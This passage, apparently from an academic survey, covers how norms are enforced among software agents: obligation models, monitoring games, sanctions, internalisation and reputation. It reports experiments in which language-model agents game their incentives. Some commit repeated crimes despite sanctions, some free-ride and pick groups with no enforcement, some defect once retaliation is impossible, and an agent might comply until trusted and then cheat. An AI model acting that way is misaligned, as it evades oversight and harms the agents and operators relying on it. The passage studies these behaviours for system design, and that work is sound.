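Violations by language-model agents are also harder to explain. When an N-2APL agent crosses the courtyard, its operator can check whether it had received the prohibition and what outweighed it. A language-model agent may have overlooked the rule, misread the situation or decided that something else mattered more. The remedy depends on the cause, since a higher fine can deter only an agent that takes fines into account.

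A designer could combine the two approaches by having a language model identify the norms in a situation and an explicit program decide what to do about them. Chowdhury and colleagues envisage a similar role for language models, which robots would use to recognise norms and violations. The model could turn a photograph of a no-entry sign into a prohibition, and a scheduler like N-2APL's could then weigh it against the robot's other tasks. The scheduler can only weigh prohibitions that the model identifies, so if the model misses the sign, the robot can break the rule without having decided to.

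## An obligation as a relation between two agents

Winikoff and colleagues' train passenger estimates the cost of riding without a ticket from the fine and a fixed chance of getting caught. But that chance depends on an inspector, who may check more often when more people travel without tickets. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Police, for example, have a reason to stop patrolling when drivers stop speeding.

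Boella and Lesmo avoided this fallacy in "Deliberate Normative Agents", their chapter in the 2001 volume. They treat an obligation as a relation between two agents, one that has to respect it and one that watches for violations and can punish them. The second agent is autonomous too, so the first has to predict what the second will do.

### The four parts of an obligation

Boella sets out the model in full in *Obligations and Cooperation*. An obligation has four parts:

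- The bearer is the agent that the obligation binds.
- The normative agent watches whether the bearer fulfils the obligation and can react if it doesn't.
- The content is what the bearer has to do or avoid.
- The sanction is what the normative agent does to the bearer after a violation.

"Enforcer" is a clearer name for the second agent, because a deliberate normative agent is one that decides whether to obey norms. The enforcer need not be the agent that benefits. For example, a courier's duty to keep addresses private protects its customers, but the marketplace may enforce it.

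Boella counts monitoring as part of the sanction, because an enforcer cannot punish a violation it hasn't detected. The sanction is therefore a short plan that starts with a check and often ends there. This affects the enforcer's decision, since the check uses resources even when it finds no violation.

### Predicting the enforcer's reply

The bearer goes through its possible plans and predicts, for each one, which reply would be best for the enforcer. It then chooses the plan that leaves it best off after that reply. If U_B and U_E are the utilities of the bearer and the enforcer, the bearer chooses the plan *p* with the highest value of

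U_B(*p*, *r*\*(*p*)), where *r*\*(*p*) is the reply *r* that gives the highest U_E(*p*, *r*).

For example, suppose a delivery robot owes a customer 2 units of compensation if a parcel is late, and being on time uses 1 unit of extra battery power. The robot would be on time if it expected to pay the compensation. But if a claim would take the customer's agent 3 units of effort, the agent will not claim, so the robot does better to be late. If the compensation were 10 units, the agent would gain 7 by claiming, and the robot would be on time.

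### The monitoring game

A late parcel is obvious to the customer. The rule is harder to apply when the enforcer cannot see what the bearer did, because its reply then depends on what it believes and not on the bearer's actual plan. It should monitor if

chance of a violation × chance of detecting it × value of sanctioning it > cost of monitoring.

The numbers in this example are invented. A courier agent must delete each customer's address after delivery, and doing so lowers its payoff by 2. The marketplace has an auditing agent. An audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 2, detects a kept address with a probability of 0.3 and never accuses an innocent courier. The sanction lowers the courier's payoff by 10, and sanctioning a violator raises the auditor's payoff by 20. The table shows average payoffs, with the courier's first.

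| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Courier deletes the address | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Courier keeps the address | −3, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the courier is certain that the auditor will check, it deletes the address, because it would rather lose 2 than 3. But if the auditor is certain that the courier will delete the address, the auditor does better not to audit. Without audits, the courier keeps the addresses, which makes auditing worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two agents make, one of them would do better by changing its choice.

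Both agents must act at random, with the right probabilities, for neither to gain by changing its strategy. The courier is indifferent between keeping and deleting an address when the chance of an audit, multiplied by 3, equals 2, so the auditor checks two deliveries in three. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when the chance of a violation, multiplied by 6 (30% of 20), equals 2, so the courier keeps one address in three. Over 90 deliveries, the courier would on average keep 30 addresses and the auditor would make 60 checks, of which 20 would concern a kept address and 6 would detect it. The auditor would gain 120 from the sanctions and lose 120 on audits. The courier would lose 60 for its 30 violations, or 2 each, the same as it would have lost by deleting the addresses.

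Neither agent has to choose at random. If there are many couriers whose costs differ slightly, each can always act the same way, and the auditor still faces a one-in-three chance of a violation because it doesn't know how a given courier acts.

### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

Two formulas give the mixture for other numbers:

- monitoring rate = cost of complying ÷ (chance of detection × cost of the sanction to the bearer)
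- violation rate = cost of monitoring ÷ (chance of detection × value of sanctioning to the enforcer)

| Change to the illustration | Auditor checks | Courier violates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| An audit detects 60% of violations | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| An audit costs 1 instead of 2 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| The sanction costs the courier 20 instead of 10 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Deleting an address costs 1 instead of 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
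| The sanction costs the courier 5 instead of 10 | Always | Always |

Better detection reduces both violations and audits. Doubling the sanction lets the auditor check half as often but doesn't reduce violations. Tsebelis proved that this holds for all games of this form, and that making compliance more attractive doesn't increase it either. The violation rate has to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, so it depends on the auditor's payoffs and not on the courier's. This result no longer holds in the last row, where the sanction is 5. A courier that violates there loses only 1.5 on average even if the auditor always checks, so it always violates.

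A higher fine deters violations if the enforcer's behaviour stays the same. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) distinguishes this partial effect from the equilibrium effect, in which both sides adjust. The size of the fine also matters if the enforcer keeps the money. If raising the sanction from 10 to 20 also raised its value to the auditor from 20 to 30, the violation rate would fall from 3 in 9 to 2 in 9.

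Experiments with people support only parts of the theory. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) divided 196 people into "inspectees", who could steal money from each other, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Higher punishment led to less inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) used a different laboratory game and found that potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected but not to the size of the sanction, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, the punishers did not respond to the size of the sanction either, only to the quality of the evidence.

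According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector that can commit to its mixed strategy gets the other party to act legally as long as inspections remain. In the illustration, an auditor committed to checking slightly more than two deliveries in three would make deletion the courier's better choice. The auditor would then lose about 1.33 units per delivery on audits that find nothing. This is worthwhile if each kept address does it more than 4 units of harm, since without the commitment the courier would keep a third of the addresses. The auditor would still gain 2 units by skipping a check, so its owner would have to remove its freedom to skip. Boella and Lesmo's enforcer is autonomous, but in this case an enforcer with less autonomy does better.

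### Why a bearer may rationally violate an obligation

A bearer can recognise an obligation and still have good reason to violate it. Complying may leave it worse off than the sanction would, or prevent it from reaching a more important goal. The sanction may also never come, because the enforcer doesn't check for violations, misses this one, or finds it and decides that punishing it isn't worth the effort. A bearer that anticipates how the enforcer will act can make these outcomes more likely, for instance by hiding the evidence or by becoming so useful that the enforcer would lose by excluding it.

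*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) gives a rough calculation of this kind for a simulated town of ten agents that all ran on a Grok model. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if somebody proved a report against it. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of all crimes. The expected penalty was about 69 points when a signed record of every action made proof certain, and about 34 when a report had to rely on witnesses. Both were less than the 80 points gained. To offset the gain, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes if there was a signed record, or 78% if reports relied on witnesses.

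Over five runs of each kind, reports led to proof 92% of the time with the record and 42% of the time with witnesses. Nine of the ten agents committed a total of 11 crimes with the record and 28 with witnesses. The tenth, Anchor, committed 107 with the record and 126 with witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but they did not stop it. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. This is consistent with Boella and Lesmo's model, in which a sanction influences only a bearer that wants to avoid it. An enforcer that knew Anchor's goals would have looked for a different sanction.

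### What happens if the bearer refuses the sanction

Many sanctions need the cooperation of the obligation's bearer. A fine, for example, is itself an obligation, because the bearer has to pay it. If the bearer refuses, the enforcer can go to court, and if the bearer ignores the court, bailiffs can seize its property. The sanction for breaking each obligation is the next step in the chain. The chain ends with coercion, which the enforcer can carry out without the bearer's cooperation.

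The bearer can reason backwards along this chain. Suppose the marketplace fines the courier 10. If the courier refuses, an arbitrator orders it to pay 12, and if it refuses again, the marketplace takes 15 from its deposit. The courier would pay the arbitrator 12 rather than lose 15, so it does better to pay the 10 at once, and the marketplace never has to take the deposit. But if the courier has no deposit and can register again under a new name, the marketplace cannot carry out the last threat, and the courier has no reason to pay at any stage. In software, the last step is often a form of regimentation, in which a program that holds the deposit can transfer it automatically and the courier cannot prevent this.

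Coercion does not explain why the enforcer makes an effort. The auditor may itself bear an obligation to monitor, with the marketplace's owner as its enforcer, but the owner then has to check that the auditor is monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. If the auditor reports no violations, the couriers may be honest or the auditor may have stopped checking. Under these conditions, raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring that the authority can get from the agent. A software marketplace can reduce the problem by logging every audit, although a log may not show how carefully the auditor looked. This second chain has to end with somebody who has their own reason to enforce the norm, such as an owner who would lose business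 if couriers kept customers' addresses.

### What the agents must know about each other

Each agent has to know the other's payoffs to find the mixture, and a small error can make a large difference. If the auditor wrongly believes that deleting an address lowers a courier's payoff by 1 instead of 2, it will check only one time in three. A violation then lowers the courier's payoff by only 1 on average, which is less than deletion does, so the courier keeps every address. Such errors are likely in an open system, because agents from different makers have no reason to reveal their payoffs truthfully.

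The auditor would eventually notice the violations and check more often. But learning doesn't necessarily lead to the mixture. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models violators and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, the rates of violation and inspection circle around the mixture without settling. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour from each group. Violations are then more likely to die out if the penalty is high, or barely larger than the gain from a violation, than if it is in between. So the size of a fine can affect violations among agents that learn by imitation, even though it doesn't in the mixture.

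The same problem arises when developers train one language model to check another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a "solver" to write code or decline a problem, and an "auditor" to find bugs in the code. Stronger penalties for bad answers can deter the solver from giving them, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to check. In the theoretical game, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and training does not generally lead to the stable mixture of choices. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a program that kept adjusting both models' rewards. The share of the solver's samples with a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% when rewards were fixed. They trained only one pair of models with each method, so the difference may be partly due to chance. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver again gave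 fewer wrong answers, but it also declined many more problems. The operator of an open system could not use this method directly because it has no access to the training of other owners' agents.

Boella and Lesmo's bearer must also be able to predict the enforcer's reply. Language-model agents seem capable of this kind of prediction in simple games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. When the agents knew which round would be the last, every game ended in an attack. In theory, agents that reason backwards from the last round would do this, because an agent that expects an attack in that round has a reason to attack earlier. But the models may have learned about such games in training, and an enforcer is much harder to predict when it is unfamiliar and the bearer doesn't know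 what it would lose by enforcing the obligation.

Bearers' beliefs about enforcement may matter as much as the enforcement itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues told one group of agents that a reported crime "is always proven" and the other only that it "may be proven". Both statements were true, so the drop from 28 crimes to 11 may be due to the statement, the better proof or both. The researchers helped design the record system they tested, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their runs.

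### Whether an obligation needs a sanction

Boella and Lesmo's model makes the sanction part of the obligation. The delivery robot is still obliged to be on time when it doesn't expect the customer's agent to claim compensation, because the contract provides for a sanction. The robot can therefore follow the decision rule and be late while still being obliged, under the definition, to be on time.

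A promise with no penalty is a harder case. Blame could count as the sanction, but nobody can blame an agent for breaking a promise that only a dead person knew about. It seems more plausible that sanctions explain why a self-interested bearer complies, not why it is obliged. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) distinguishes the obligations that agents negotiate from the "control system" of sanctions and rewards attached to them. It also cites Conte and colleagues' view that an agent may accept a norm for reasons other than external punishment, such as praise, a bad conscience or the values the norm serves.

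Agents with such reasons would comply even when nobody checks, but adding them to the monitoring game may not reduce violations. Suppose that half of the couriers always delete addresses and the auditor cannot tell which ones. The other half can then violate two times in three before auditing becomes worthwhile, so the overall violation rate remains one in three. The rate falls only if more than two thirds of the couriers are conscientious, in which case the auditor stops checking and the rest violate every time.

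## Whether agents should obey from fear of sanctions or for the norm's own sake

In the monitoring game, an auditor that adjusts its checks can cancel out the effect of conscientious couriers. In their chapter of the 2001 volume, Conte and Castelfranchi instead consider unreliable punishment, and they expect agents' reasons for obeying to matter a great deal in that case.

### Calculating agents and normative agents

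On one view of how norms work, a norm influences an agent through incentives, which are extra utility that an outside party provides for actions that benefit everyone. On another view, a norm is a prescription, and an agent follows it because it is a norm. A calculating agent responds only to incentives, while a normative agent also has an intrinsic motive to obey.

Conte and Castelfranchi expect that when punishment is uncertain, violations will spread quickly among calculating agents, until compliance declines sharply or even collapses. Among normative agents, they expect compliance to fluctuate or decline gradually. These are expectations rather than experimental results.

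An invented example shows how a collapse could happen. Suppose 100 couriers each make one delivery a day, and deleting the customer's address costs a courier 2 units. The marketplace can fine at most five violators a day, 10 units each. Keeping the address is worthwhile if the chance of a fine is below 20%, which happens when more than 25 couriers do it. If a software fault makes 30 couriers keep customers' addresses one day, the chance falls to 17%. Couriers that expect the same chance the next day will all violate the norm, and the chance will then fall to 5%.

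Now suppose that only 40 of the couriers are pure calculators. Another 30 value following the norm at 1 unit, and the last 30 value it at 2 units or more. After the same fault, the 40 calculators violate the norm and the chance of a fine falls to 12.5%. The violations stop at 40 because a courier that values the norm at 1 unit violates it only when the chance drops below 10%. However, calculators with different deletion costs would also start violating the norm at different chances of a fine, so a gradual decline in compliance would not prove that agents care about norms.

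Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms"*, argues that people who issue norms want others to comply from a particular motive. His example is a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a seat. If a passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, because he pities her, or because she offers him two dollars, she can sit down, but he has not acknowledged her right. The motive matters in practice because she owes him gratitude for a favour but not for respecting her right.

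In his view, sanctions are for cases where the norm has already failed, and they serve mainly to communicate that the conduct was wrong. He describes the paradox that people use punishment to teach others to obey norms for reasons other than avoiding punishment. Teaching this is worthwhile because an agent that monitors itself needs less supervision and can hardly hide a violation from itself.

But Castelfranchi acknowledges that obedience for the norm's own sake also has a disadvantage. A child may brush its teeth to obey its mother without knowing about tooth decay, and citizens often obey laws whose purpose they don't understand. Such people will also obey a norm that serves only the legislators. A calculating agent will too, if the fine is large enough.

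### What happens when punishment stops

Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction*, come close to testing the 2001 prediction. They simulated 100 agents that met in pairs and chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector that met a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. Agents that had cooperated could then punish defectors by reducing their payoff. A punishing agent that had recognised a norm of cooperation could also tell the defector that it had violated this norm. The paper uses the word "sanction" only for punishment with such a message.

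An agent in this model is more likely to cooperate if cooperation has recently benefited it, or if the norm is salient in the group. Salience rises by 0.99 for each punishment with a message and by 0.33 for each punishment without one. It also rises by 0.33 when another agent complies, and falls by 0.66 when a defector goes unpunished.

When punishment took 5 units from a defector, cooperation spread with or without messages. Adding messages cut the total cost of punishment by about 17%, because agents had to punish less often. When punishment took only 3 units, cooperation spread only if punishment came with messages and at least 70 of the 100 agents knew the norm from the start. Andrighetto and Villatoro made punishment impossible after step 600, and agents that had received messages kept cooperating longer than those that had not. Andrighetto and Villatoro suggest that this would give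 a designer time to restore enforcement.

This supports the idea that a salient norm delays a decline, but because the agents had the same design in both conditions, the experiment compares two kinds of punishment, not calculating agents with normative ones. The result also follows largely from the weights, since a punishment with a message raises salience three times as much as one without. The same weights suggest that normative agents can have a tipping point too. If we ignore an agent's own conduct, the norm's salience for that agent starts to fall once more than a third of the agents it observes defect unpunished.

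### Following a norm without calculating

In *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015) modelled how an agent might stop calculating whether to obey a norm and instead internalise it, which means following it as an end in itself. In their simulation, 50 agents request services, such as computing time, from each other. Sharing a service keeps the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent does best by requesting services and never sharing its own.

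At first, an agent estimates how likely it is to be punished and complies if the risk seems too high. It internalises the norm when two conditions hold:

1. The norm's salience has reached its maximum.
2. The agent's calculation has produced the same decision at least ten times in a row.

From then on, the agent complies without comparing costs and benefits, but it keeps track of the norm's salience. It abandons the norm if that salience falls to zero and a competing norm for the same situation has become more salient. Villatoro and colleagues expect internalisation to save computing time but concede that their experiments do not show this.

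They tested whether agents could adapt when circumstances favoured a different norm. The first norm required agents always to share, and the second required them to share only while they could still provide high quality. In the first 2,000 steps, providers had unlimited capacity and the agents internalised the first norm. When capacity dropped to three clients per provider, they switched to the second. They returned to the first after step 5,000, when clients began to accept low quality, and to the second after step 15,000, when clients became demanding again. Agents never recognised the norms if none of them knew the norms at the start, but it was enough for 10% to know them.

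Villatoro and colleagues then mixed these agents with learners that repeated whatever action had brought the highest reward. The success rate of requests rose in proportion to the number of internalising agents, because the learners asked for services but did not share. The comparison favours internalisation because the internalising agents ignored their own losses when deciding whether to punish others, while the learners never punished, since doing so reduced their reward. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the agents' willingness to enforce the norm at a loss, which the programmers built in.

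Punishment remained available throughout the study, so the results do not show what internalising agents do once punishment stops. Under the rule for abandoning a norm, an agent would keep following an internalised norm that had no competitor, even if all the agents around it had stopped. That makes compliance stable but also lets free riders exploit the agent indefinitely.

The agents could break an internalised norm in an emergency, as the delivery robot should when it carries a defibrillator. But other agents counted each exception as an unpunished violation, which lowered the norm's salience. If robots of this design often crossed the courtyard to reach patients, they would go back to calculating whether to obey the no-entry rule. Agents that recognised justified exceptions would avoid this problem.

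### Punishment with and without a message

Experiments with people provide better evidence on messages. In *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), 144 students played a public goods game for 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could punish, giving up 1 token to take 3 from another member. Another third could send a free message stating how much one should contribute and why. The rest could do both. The table shows average contributions.

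| Available in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups with both options contributed the most and punished much less, assigning 0.16 punishment points on average, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only punish. Their net earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were also 31% higher than those of the punishment-only groups. In the last ten rounds, when nobody could punish or send messages, they still contributed slightly more than at the start. The punishment-only groups had started about 2 tokens lower, probably by chance, but were more than 5 tokens behind by the last ten rounds.

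Messages alone had little lasting effect, which counts against relying on prescriptions without incentives. Andrighetto and colleagues think that compliance declined because people saw others ignore the norm without consequences.

The experiment doesn't show why the combination worked. Each message included an amount, so people also learned from it how much they had to contribute to avoid punishment, which a purely calculating agent would find useful. But such an agent would have stopped contributing when punishment ended, and many people didn't. They may have internalised the norm, or they may have continued because the rest of their group did. Simulated agents that gave equal weight to their payoffs and the norm produced a similar pattern, but their cooperation fell faster than people's after round 20.

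Punishment can also convey a message without words. In *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2012), each participant played with three simulated partners, and punishment always reduced the participant's payoff to zero. People cooperated more if all three partners had punished them than if one or two had. The financial loss was the same either way, so Villatoro and colleagues suggest that people took joint punishment as a sign that the group was defending a norm.

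The punisher's motives also seem to matter. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people contributed less to others after punishment by a third party who was paid to punish. They argue that payment obscures what punishment communicates about the norm and the punisher's motives. If software agents or their owners respond the same way, a marketplace should not let its auditor keep the fines, even though keeping them would encourage the auditor to check.

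### The case for incentives

Incentives have a practical advantage in an open system because the operator does not need access to an agent's design. A marketplace can take a fine from a courier agent's deposit, whoever built the agent. To rely on internalised norms, the marketplace would have to persuade every maker to build them in, and a maker who leaves them out can gain from other agents' restraint.

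The operator also cannot tell from a record of good conduct why a stranger's agent complied. Its maker could have programmed it to comply until it is trusted and then cheat when the gain is large.

Agents without any concept of a norm can respond well to punishment. In the 2012 experiment, Villatoro and colleagues also tested simulated agents that learned only from their payoffs. With three punishers, these agents cooperated almost as much as people did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a similar result from *Law in Silico*, a simulation in which language-model agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions if they thought the punishment was more severe.

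Incentives depend on detecting violations, though, and sanctions did not stop Anchor, the conflict-seeking agent in the simulated town. A marketplace can at least combine the two approaches with little effort by stating in every penalty notice which norm the agent broke and what it should have done. This helps a calculating agent avoid the next fine and gives an agent that cares about norms another reason to comply.

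### Free riding by reasoning models

Language-model agents may differ in how much they rely on calculation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60%, and its members shared the total equally.

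In the group with sanctions, each agent received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing others. For each token it spent, it could give another agent 1 token or take away 3. Agents could not identify each other from one round to the next, and their instructions did not include a goal.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
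|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
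| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

All the conventional models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 on average. One o1-mini agent wrote that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is how Conte and Castelfranchi's calculating agent would reason. The agents chose their own groups, and those running on o1-mini chose the one without enforcement 72% of the time. In an open system, calculating agents may likewise move to a marketplace where nobody punishes them.

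The conventional models also cooperated with little actual punishment. They used sanctions mainly to reward each other, and GPT-4o agents almost never punished, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The possibility of punishment may still have influenced the models.

These results do not show that reasoning itself causes free riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the conventional ones in other aspects of their training. Contributions by o3-mini even rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each, and ran the other models five times each. The difference between Llama and o1-mini remained when they varied the rules and wording for those two models.

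Later experiments with newer models and other games do not support a general link between reasoning and free riding. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and the version that reasons before answering did so 26.5% of the time. *CoopEval* (2026) similarly found that a Gemini model performed about equally well in social dilemmas with and without reasoning. Self-interest appeared as a justification in around 90% of the models' explanations in that study.

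The type of game also matters. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The models switched to full cooperation when the researchers told them that the other player was sufficiently similar to them, with a similarity score of 60–80%. This cooperation could also be calculated, because an agent that expects its opponent to make the same choice does better by cooperating.

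### What counts as an inner motive in a trained model

Developers train language models partly by rewarding some answers over others, so a model's concern for a norm may come from incentives. That doesn't make the concern less real, since people also learn to care about norms through praise and punishment. The important question is whether the model still follows the norm when it has nothing to gain.

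The last round of a repeated game is one test of whether an agent cooperates only from fear of sanctions, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but it never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. An operator who had seen only the first nine rounds could easily have trusted the Gemini model as well.

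Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness even in the last round. But he concedes that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that older and smaller Qwen 2.5 models also failed to defect in the last round of a public goods game. Teo argues that the models recognise the general type of game and play accordingly, without working out what the last round changes. So an agent may keep cooperating because it cares about the other player or because it hasn't noticed that it could safely defect.

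Even genuine concern for the other player differs from respect for a norm. Villatoro and colleagues point out that people's reasons for following a norm can change as they internalise it more deeply. Someone who gave up meat on ethical grounds may later avoid it because they dislike the taste, and a driver brakes at a red light out of habit. Both still comply, but the norm is no longer their reason for doing so.

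An experimenter could test why an agent complies with a norm by first making violations undetectable and telling the agent so. An agent that complies only from fear of sanctions should then stop. In a second test, a legitimate authority would repeal the norm. An agent that had complied because it was a norm might then act differently, while one that had complied out of habit or concern for others would continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody tells the players that they ought to cooperate, so cooperation in the last round cannot show that they respect a norm.

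Vaid's programming experiments are closer to the first test because the agents had an explicit rule to follow. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat is consistent with following rules for their own sake, but the model might also have suspected that someone would check its work later.

An operator that found such a motive could not rely on it for long, because an owner can replace the model behind an agent without telling anyone. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. A deposit would still be in place after the model was replaced.

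## Reputation as a way to enforce norms

A marketplace can fine an agent by taking money from its deposit. Agents without that authority can still penalize a violator by telling each other what it did. An agent's reputation is what other agents believe and tell each other about its past conduct. In the 1990s, Conte, Castelfranchi and Paolucci used a simulation to study whether reputation can make it worthwhile to follow a norm that others break.

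### A world where agents fight over food

Conte and Castelfranchi built the first version of the simulation in 1995. *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999) describes its rules. Fifty agents live on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and each starts with a strength of 40. The grid always holds 25 food items worth 20 units of strength each, because a new item appears at a random place whenever an agent eats one. An agent loses 1 unit of strength when it moves and 4 when it attacks. Eating takes time, so a neighbour can attack an agent that is eating and take its food.

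Food that appears in an agent's own cell or right next to it belongs to that agent. If no free food is available at a lower cost, an agent may attack a neighbour according to one of three rules:

- Blind agents attack any neighbour that is eating.
- Strategic agents attack only if the neighbour is no stronger than they are.
- Normative agents do not attack a neighbour that is eating its own food.

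The table shows averages over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds, with all 50 agents following the same rule. Inequality is the standard deviation of the agents' strength.

| Rule | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

The normative population did best on all three measures. Attacks use up strength and only move food from one agent to another, so a population that fights less has more strength left.

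Saam and Harrer rebuilt the simulation and found the same order, but they also showed that the norm does not always reduce inequality. They let pairs of agents leave their strength to two children. When the children inherited equal shares, the normative population was again the most equal. When one child got 90%, the norm protected these large inheritances too, and the normative population became the least equal, with a standard deviation of 11,392 compared with 7,662 for blind agents.

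### Why norm followers lose to cheaters

Conte and Castelfranchi also tested a population in which half the agents were normative and half strategic. The strategic agents reached an average strength of 5,897, and the normative ones only 2,634. The strategic agents did better than they had among themselves because half of their neighbours now left their food alone. The average for the whole population was about 4,266, which is lower than when all the agents were strategic.

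Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) then gave the norm followers a memory for cheaters, and in a further experiment let them share what they remembered. The procedure has five steps:

1. A norm follower assumes at first that every other agent respects the norm.
2. If another agent attacks it while it is eating its own food, it records the attacker as a cheater.
3. From then on, it ignores that cheater's ownership and attacks it on the same terms as a strategic agent would.
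4. With gossip, it also copies the records of neighbouring norm followers, unless it has recorded the neighbour as a cheater.
5. It can then take food from a cheater that has never attacked it.

| What norm followers know | Cheaters' strength | Norm followers' strength | Cheaters' attacks | Norm followers' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,897 | 2,634 | 3,168 | 2,034 |
| Their own experience | 5,973 | 3,764 | 3,142 | 1,284 |
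| Their own experience and gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 2,417 | 2,031 |

Norm followers are slow to identify cheaters when each relies only on its own experience. With 25 agents of each type, every cheater has to attack every norm follower before all the norm followers know all the cheaters, which takes 625 attacks. If news of each attack spread instantly, 25 attacks would be enough, one by each cheater.

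Gossip raised the norm followers' strength by 970 and lowered the cheaters' by 1,005, so it shifted the burden of the norm onto the cheaters while hardly changing the population's average strength. The total number of attacks also stayed at about 4,400, because the norm followers attacked more often and the cheaters less often. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, suggest that gossip may also push cheaters indirectly towards obeying the norm, but the simulation cannot test this because its agents cannot change type.

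Saam and Harrer doubt that the norm followers' attacks on cheaters are sanctions. Nobody imposed the norm on the cheaters, so they cannot violate it, and the only agents that break their own norm are the norm followers who rob cheaters. The norm works like the rules of a club whose members respect each other's property but not that of outsiders. That may be enough for a group of software agents that want protection from cheaters, but it is not a norm for the whole system.

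Castelfranchi and colleagues also varied the conditions. Without gossip, norm followers never kept up with cheaters, however crowded the grid was. When the two types were equally common, norm followers did best by attacking only those known cheaters who were no stronger than themselves. When the numbers were unequal, they did better by attacking known cheaters regardless of strength. Conte and Paolucci continued this work in a 2002 book, which Squazzoni reviews in *Reputation in Artificial Societies*. In a version where agents reproduce, norm followers outbred cheaters only if their offspring inherited their parents' knowledge of others' reputations.

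### Judging agents by their group

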